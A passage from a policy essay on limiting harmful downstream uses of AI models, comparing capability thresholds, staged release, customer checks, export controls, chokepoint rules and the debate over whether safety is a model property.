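| Live captions | 200,000 deaf or hard-of-hearing people | Wrong words, which users often notice | Publishes accuracy figures for different accents |
| Notes of medical consultations | 10,000 clinicians | Invented symptoms or drugs in a patient's record | Tests the model on medical speech and marks doubtful passages |
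| A log of what each employee says | 2,000 employers with 100,000 staff | Covert surveillance | Leaves speaker identification out of the downloadable version |

The estimate for clinicians assumes that 200,000 of them already dictate their notes and that 5 percent will switch. If each records 2,000 consultations a year, the model will write 20 million notes a year. If 1 percent of the notes contain invented text, 40 percent of those inventions could do harm, and doctors miss one in ten, about 8,000 potentially harmful errors a year would remain in patients' records.

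A warning that persuaded a tenth of the clinicians not to use the model would prevent 800 of these errors, while halving the rate of invented text would prevent 4,000. Even if the estimated number of adopters is ten times too high, halving the rate would still prevent 400 errors a year, which probably justifies a few weeks of testing.

It is less clear whether the developer should leave out speaker identification. Doing so would make the captions worse for deaf users, who want to know who is talking. And if another open model already identifies speakers well, an employer can combine the two, so the developer would have made its own model less useful without preventing much surveillance.

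### What a search for lead users will miss

Kaulartz and von Hippel's method works only where people describe their inventions openly, and they expected it to find few industrial users, who develop things for private profit. The people a safety team most wants to find, such as fraudsters and employers who secretly record their staff, are even less likely to post. Finding no harmful adaptations on a forum is therefore weak evidence that nobody is making them. Records of closed accounts and reports by security investigators can fill only part of this gap.

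Past needs may also be a poor guide to how people will use new capabilities. The method finds things people have already built, and von Hippel doubts that anyone could predict which users will produce the most valuable innovations. If a new model can do something no earlier model could, there may be no adaptations to find. People may have wanted the capability for years without writing about it, because they thought it was impossible.

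Developers can test for such capabilities directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing open-weight models for worst-case misuse before release, including by retraining them to do harm. A lead-user search is better suited to common uses with moderate harms, such as medical notes, where the hard part is knowing what people want. For rare and extreme harms, knowing what the model can do is more important.

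### Capability thresholds

Several developers have written policies that depend on a model's capabilities instead of its stated purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security.

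A developer can apply a threshold without listing every use or persuading every user to obey a rule, but someone still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and that involves imagining how people would use them. Anthropic calls its limits "capability and usage thresholds". They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI development.

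Companies can also move their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and has gone through nine versions since September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the February 2026 version as the policy's most significant update yet, and says the old policy set the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic issued four more versions by July, including one in May that revised a threshold. Some revision is sensible when the science changes this quickly, but companies can also rewrite their limits under commercial pressure, which makes those limits weaker than they look.

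Law can make these commitments firmer. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers define levels of severe risk in advance, test their models against them, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

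The code puts the burden on a company that regulators can identify, rather than on millions of users, as an acceptable use policy does. But it focuses narrowly on large-scale harm, so it does little about a clinic that trusts a faulty transcript or an employer that ranks CVs with a chatbot.

### Staged release, toolkits and customer checks

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as it learns more. Anthropic let the launch partners in Project Glasswing use its Mythos Preview model to find and fix security flaws, then gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Staged release gives defenders a head start and gives the developer time to see how people use the model, though how security teams at large organisations use it will reveal little about what a fraudster would do with it.

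The developer can reverse any of these steps until it releases the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence of safety. That warning is slightly too strong, because the record provides some evidence about the models people already have, though little about much more capable ones.

A toolkit prevents some uses by limiting what users can build. International Flavors and Fragrances, a supplier to food companies, lets its customers modify flavours and then manufactures the results, so every modified flavour passes through its factory before reaching the market. An AI developer could similarly fine-tune models for its customers on its own servers and test each one before customers can use it. *Innovating with Generative AI* suggests that firms could become "publishers" that select and distribute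 what their users create, which would give them another chance to reject something harmful.

A general-purpose model is itself a toolkit, but it puts hardly any limits on what people can make. A developer can narrow that range by selling a transcription app instead of open access to the underlying model. People with unusual needs may then switch to an open-weight model.

Customer checks limit who gets a capability. Anthropic blocks requests to develop ransomware because they have almost no legitimate defensive purpose. It also restricts the search for software vulnerabilities, but can relax this limit for professionals in its verification programme. Such checks depend on facts the developer can verify. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United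 States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

Customer checks are incompatible with letting anyone download a model. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers and so destroy "the core of open access", while doing little to address domestic misuse.

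### Rules on harmful acts and at chokepoints

Laws against fraud, discrimination and computer intrusion apply whatever tool the offender used. They apply even when a model is passed on without its licence terms, and a legislature can write them without knowing that a particular model exists. Henderson and Lemley preferred such laws to private licence terms. But police and regulators still have to find the offender, often after the damage is done, and a fraudster in another country may be out of their reach.

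A chokepoint is a step that many harmful uses require and that relatively few organisations control. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The action against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike targeted a chokepoint, the servers that criminals relied on.

Governments could try to control repurposing through the companies that host models. Lawfare discusses reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Making hosts liable would affect public services that run Chinese models, but not someone who runs a copy at home. It would also restrict models by country of origin, which is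 a poor measure of how dangerous they are. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers and regulators expect too much from changes to models. They say that whether an output is safe depends mostly on context the model doesn't have.

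One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, a model that never wrote anything false could still summarise true stories for someone who planned to present them misleadingly.

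If this is right, capability limits have much the same weakness as intended-use policies, because both require someone to separate good uses from bad ones before the relevant facts exist. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm happens, for example in email filters and lists of dangerous websites. They also see value in monitoring accounts on hosted models.

They allow a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew this exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person agreed. A developer can still block all nude images, which they consider a worthwhile trade. The correction weakens their general claim a little, because it shows that a limit on the model can be justified even when the model can't identify the harmful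 cases, provided that people lose little from a blanket refusal.

They also recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for open models that detect software vulnerabilities. By 2026 Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because it could detect them, so these judgements can go out of date within two years.

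Cullen replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, but they disagree about how often such work is the best option.

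The case for limiting the model is strongest when the possible harm is severe and nobody can control how the model is used after release. The Singapore Consensus notes that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards relatively easily, and that the risks of release cross borders and cannot be reversed. One of its priorities is therefore to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But it also calls for making society more resilient to misuse, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

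Phishing and biological weapons need different treatment, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 100 million people each gain $20 a year from help with emails, and criminals use the same help to steal an extra $200 million a year. Refusing to write emails would prevent that $200 million in fraud but lose $2 billion in benefits. Now suppose 20,000 researchers each gain $5,000 a year from detailed help with dangerous pathogens, or $100 million in total. If releasing that capability adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, ten times the benefit.

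The second result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. At one in 20,000, the expected loss would fall to $50 million, and the release would look worthwhile. The probability should also include only the risk that the release adds, so withholding the capability achieves much less if another open model already provides it. A developer might avoid much of this dilemma by offering the capability only to verified researchers on a hosted model, but it can't do that after publishing weights that contain the capability.

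Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their approach has a drawback too. Email providers, schools and ordinary people have to pay for the defences that developers leave to them, and they conclude that no existing legal tool makes developers pay their share. Email providers have had decades to improve their filters, but there may be no comparable defence ready when a model makes a new kind of attack possible. This is another reason to test models for such capabilities before release.

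Each of these safeguards still depends on at least one of the four conditions of an intended-use policy, but several rely on a smaller number of companies or officials, instead of millions of users, to meet a condition.

| Safeguard | Must someone foresee the use? | Must a rule reach the user? | Must someone detect a breach? | Must a sanction follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Only the dangerous capability and the kind of harm | No, if the model lacks the capability; otherwise its safeguards must stay in place | Yes, the developer's tests must reveal the capability | Yes, someone must hold the developer to its threshold |
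| EU code of practice | Only broad types of severe harm | No, it applies to the developer | Yes, regulators must be able to check the developer | Yes, against the developer |
| Staged release | Less so, because early use reveals some of it | Yes, for those given early access | Yes, during each stage | Yes, the developer must be willing to stop or delay the next stage |
| Toolkits that limit what users can build | Only what the tools make possible | No, the limits are part of the product | Only if users can get round the limits | Only if users can get round the limits |
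| Customer checks | Yes, to decide which capabilities need a check | Yes, at sign-up | Yes, because a verified customer can still misuse the model | Yes, by ending access |
| Laws against harmful acts | Only the harm, not the model or method | Yes, though not through the model's licence | Yes, often after the harm | Yes, and the offender must be within reach |
| Controls at chokepoints | Only the step that the harmful use depends on | No, but it must reach the host or supplier | Yes, by the host, supplier or an investigator | Yes, by cutting off the service or supply |
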